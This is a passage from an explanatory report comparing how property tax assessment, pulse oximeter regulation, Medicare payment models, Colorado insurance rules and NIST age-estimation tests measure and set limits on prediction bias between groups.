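The VEI leaves out the middle of the market unless an analyst examines it separately. In the same example, the third quarter had a median ratio of 0.75, well below the second quarter's 0.86. The number of groups also jumps from four with 500 sales to ten with 501, so one extra sale could change the result.

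### What counts as a cheap home

All these measures need a way to decide which homes are cheap, and sorting by true value gives different results from sorting by predicted value. This is the same distinction as the one between separation and sufficiency. In the hospital model from earlier, each extra $1,000 in a patient's true cost lowers the average error by $400, because the model underpredicts high costs and overpredicts low ones. The model therefore looks regressive when patients are sorted by true cost. But the average error is zero at every level of predicted cost, so an auditor who sorted patients by prediction would find nothing wrong.

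IAAO warns that sorting by sale price tends to make assessments look regressive, while sorting by assessed value tends to make them look progressive. The PRB and VEI therefore use the average of the two, after dividing the assessed value by the median ratio. (The draft's printed VEI formula omits a 0.5 that this average needs, which is probably a slip.)

Averaging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the hospital model, each extra $1,000 in the average of true and predicted cost still lowers the average error by about $286. The 2013 standard warned analysts not to detect inequity by comparing groups sorted by value, because the results are least reliable for the highest and lowest groups, which are the two groups the VEI compares.

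None of the three measures checks for racial disparities. Suppose an assessor values every home in one neighbourhood 10% too high and every home in another 10% too low. If the two neighbourhoods have the same wide mix of prices, the PRD is 1.00 and the PRB is close to zero, whoever lives there. The VEI could reach 20%, because overassessed homes are slightly more likely to be sorted into the top group, but the error would appear as a gap between cheap and expensive homes.

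### How the limits gain legal force

IAAO has no power over assessors, but governments can adopt its standard. The Indiana Administrative Code's *"IAAO Standard on Ratio Studies" defined* incorporates the 2013 edition by reference. Lucas and Wood (2026) explained in a May presentation that Indiana assessors must still use that edition's methods when they adjust older sale prices. The Iowa Legislature's bill *H.F. 563* would require a PRD between 0.98 and 1.03 unless there was good cause for a variance.

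Any mistake in the standard can therefore spread. The 2013 edition includes a sample report on 17 sales that gives two values for the PRB, −0.035 and 0.135, and the text relies on the first. Recalculating the PRB from the listed sales gives 0.135, so ratios rise with value instead of falling. The PRD for the same sales is 0.977, which is inside the range only because IAAO rounds it to 0.98.

The new standard wasn't final as of July 2026. According to IAAO's summary of changes (2026), commenters on the first draft objected that the VEI was the only measure it discussed. According to IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026), the committee was preparing a third draft, and the board agreed that the VEI was the preferred method but assessors could use others.

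### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is usually a small clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The true value comes from a laboratory analysis of blood from an artery. Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates because they can hide a patient's need for oxygen.

Some oximeters are less accurate for people with dark skin, particularly when oxygen levels are low. An expert panel told the FDA in 2022 that this put patients at greater risk. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, recommends three tests:

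- **Overall accuracy.** The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, should be below 3 percentage points.
- **Gap between skin-tone groups.** Researchers sort participants into three groups by eye, using a ten-level colour scale. The largest gap in mean error between any two groups should be below 3.5 points when true oxygen saturation is 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points when it is higher.
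- **Gap along a continuous scale.** Researchers also measure skin colour with an instrument. The same limits apply to the change in mean error over 100 points on that scale.

The third test avoids having to divide a continuous attribute into groups, a problem that many of the measures in earlier sections couldn't handle.

The manufacturer has to show with statistical confidence that its device is within each limit. Suppose that at high oxygen levels, a device reads 0.4 points too high on average for the lightest group, 0.9 for the middle group and 1.7 for the darkest. The largest gap is 1.3 points, which is below the limit of 1.5. But if each group has 50 people, and each person's average error typically differs from the group's by 1.5 points, the standard error of the gap is 1.5 × √(2/50), or 0.3. The 95% interval then extends to about 1.9, so the device fails. To pass, it would need an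 observed gap below about 0.9.

As in the equivalence tests that Huang and Hooker used for insurance prices, the burden of proof is on the company, and a small study makes passing harder. The FDA recommends at least 150 participants and 3,000 pairs of readings, with at least a quarter of the participants in each skin-tone group.

Combining the tests also limits levelling down. A manufacturer could close the gap by making readings worse for people with light skin, but the device would still have to meet the limit on overall error.

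A device can stay within the limits despite sizeable differences between groups. At a true level of 80%, it could read 80% on average for one group and 83% for another and still pass. The group tests compare only mean errors, so they can miss readings that are more scattered for one group. The participants are healthy volunteers in a laboratory, whereas hospital patients may have poor circulation, which can also affect readings.

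The guidance would not be binding even when final, and manufacturers haven't always followed such recommendations. In 2013 the FDA recommended testing on diverse skin tones, but a study led by Johns Hopkins researchers, reported by Sleep Review, found that only 25% of the summaries for oximeters cleared since 2016 contained any of 17 search terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour. In Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues call the new draft a great step forward but warn that, without refinement, it could have unintended negative consequences.

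The FDA's page for the guidance still labelled it a draft in April 2026. In June, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page still described what would happen "when finalized".

### Payments to health plans

Medicare, the US health programme mainly for people over 65, pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member. A model adjusts the amount using the member's age, sex, recorded illnesses and other characteristics. If the model underpredicts a group's costs, insurers lose money on that group and have a reason to avoid its members.

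Analysts check for this with a *predictive ratio*:

predictive ratio = total predicted cost of a group ÷ total actual cost of the group.

A ratio of 0.95 means that the model predicts 5% too little. The three versions of the invented hospital model give:

| Version | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No group membership | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Equalised predictions | 0.95 | 1.06 |

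The ratio is the mean error divided by average cost, plus 1. It has no units but is easy to convert back to dollars. In the last row, an insurer would lose $500 per patient in group A and gain $500 per patient in group B.

The target is 1.00, but Medicare has no binding limit on how far a model's ratio can be from it. Analysts commonly treat 0.90 to 1.10 as reasonably accurate. All three versions in the table fall within that range, even though one shifts $500 per patient from one group to the other.

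Medicare has instead used predictive ratios to improve its model. It found that the model underpredicted costs for people who also had full benefits from Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. In 2017, Medicare began using separate versions of the model for people with full, partial and no Medicaid benefits.

The ratio has two weaknesses. An ordinary regression that includes group membership as an input will always give that group a ratio of exactly 1.00 in the data used to fit it, so the ratio is informative only for groups that aren't inputs to the model. The ratio also uses past spending as the true value, so it would probably have missed the main problem with the commercial tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

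### Life insurance in Colorado

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other attributes. In September 2023, the state's insurance regulator published a draft rule on how life insurers should check for this. The proposed test doesn't compare premiums with true values, because a life insurer may not learn for decades whether it charged someone the right premium.

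Under the draft, insurers would have estimated each applicant's race from their name and address, then used regression to compare the premium per $1,000 of cover between racial groups, allowing for a few factors such as age, sex and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least 5% would have led to further tests to find which data were responsible. A similar test for approvals had a limit of 5 percentage points.

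Suppose the average premium is $1.60 a year per $1,000 of cover. The 5% limit is then 8 cents, or $40 a year on a $500,000 policy that costs $800. A percentage limit is easy to understand and works equally well for small and large policies. But 5% is a round number, not an estimate of how much extra cost harms a customer.

Requiring a gap to be both large and statistically significant keeps a large insurer from failing over a trivial gap, but a small insurer with a large gap could still pass because it has too little data. Errors in estimating race could also distort the result.

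Adjusting for more factors would also change the result. A difference in health might explain part of a gap in premiums, but a health score built from shopping or credit data might only be a proxy for race.

Colorado still hadn't adopted the draft in 2025. That year, it extended a separate set of rules from life insurance to car and health insurance. Those rules cover how insurers govern their use of algorithms.

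### Facial age estimation

Some websites and shops use software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. The estimates can be checked against dates of birth, which are about as reliable as a true value can be. In May 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of six algorithms on about 11.5 million photographs from government records.

NIST's main measure is the mean absolute error in years, which it breaks down by sex, age and region of birth. On a set of visa photographs, the lowest error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in a similar test in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women than for men. No algorithm was the most accurate for every kind of photograph and every group.

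A gap in absolute error doesn't show who benefits, as the earlier comparison of error measures found. Suppose a shop sells alcohol without asking for identification if the software estimates that a customer is at least 25. The table shows what would happen to 17-year-olds in three groups if estimates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years:

| Average error | Mean absolute error | Share of 17-year-olds who could buy alcohol |
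|---|---|---|
| 2 years too low | 3.6 years | 0.6% |
| 0 | 3.2 years | 2.3% |
| 2 years too high | 3.6 years | 6.7% |

The first and last groups have the same absolute error, but 17-year-olds in the last group are about 11 times as likely to pass the age check. The shop will, however, ask adults in the first group for identification more often. NIST also measures errors at age limits like this one, where the harm is easier to see.

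NIST tests the software but doesn't set a maximum error or a maximum gap between groups. A regulator or customer has to decide what is good enough. The right limit depends on the use, since letting a child into an adult website and asking a 30-year-old for a passport aren't equally harmful.

### General standards for AI

ISO/IEC TS 12791, an international technical specification published in 2024, is meant to apply to every field. It describes ways to reduce unwanted bias in classification and regression at different stages of developing a system, but it doesn't set limits for regression like the PRD's range of 0.98 to 1.03.

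The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to support the EU's AI Act. The Act sets no numeric limit on bias, but companies that follow a standard formally adopted for the Act can presume they meet the legal requirements that standard covers. Any measure in the final standard could therefore become widely used.

A general standard could not easily set one limit for every field. A 5% gap might be reasonable for life insurance premiums, but 5% has no clear meaning for a score without a true zero, and an oximeter that read 5% too high could be dangerous. The standard could more sensibly specify how to choose a measure, calculate its uncertainty and justify a limit, and leave the number to each field.

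### What made limits possible

A field may need one agreed quantity, a trusted true value, a known direction of harm and a body with the authority to decide before it can set a limit. The five cases only partly support this.

| Field | Agreed quantity | True value | Direction of harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax | No, three competing measures | Sale price, for properties that sell | Overassessment raises an owner's tax | Voluntary, unless a government adopts it |
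| Pulse oximeters | Gap in mean error | Blood test | Overestimates can hide low oxygen | Draft, not binding |
| Medicare payments | Predictive ratio | Past spending, which may understate need | Underprediction gives insurers a reason to avoid a group | Rule of thumb only |
| Colorado life insurance | Gap in premiums, after allowing for some factors | None when the policy is sold | Higher premiums | Draft, not adopted |
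| Age estimation | Several error measures | Date of birth | Depends on the use | None from NIST |

A trusted true value doesn't guarantee a set limit. Age estimation has the best true value, but its main tester sets no limit. Limits are also possible without a true value, as in Colorado's proposal and the four-fifths rule in employment law. A true value lets a test distinguish a mistaken prediction from an accurate one that reflects a real difference between groups, which the oximeter test can do and Colorado's can't.

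Property tax assessors adopted limits without first agreeing on one measure. Their limits predate the PRB and VEI, and they still disagree about which measure to use. Known harm helps explain why each field cares about its gaps, but Medicare has no binding limit, even though the effects of underprediction there are well known.

Authority matters more for enforcing a limit than for inventing one. IAAO is a voluntary association, and its limits became influential because states adopted them. Medicare has far more power but hasn't needed a limit, probably because it builds the model itself and can change it. In property tax, oximetry and Colorado insurance, an outside body has to decide whether someone else's predictions are acceptable. That requirement fits the cases better than any of the four conditions, although NIST is a partial exception because it tests other people's software without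 having to approve it. Five cases are too few to prove the point, and none of the three fields with a formal limit or proposal yet has a limit that is both binding and consistently enforced.
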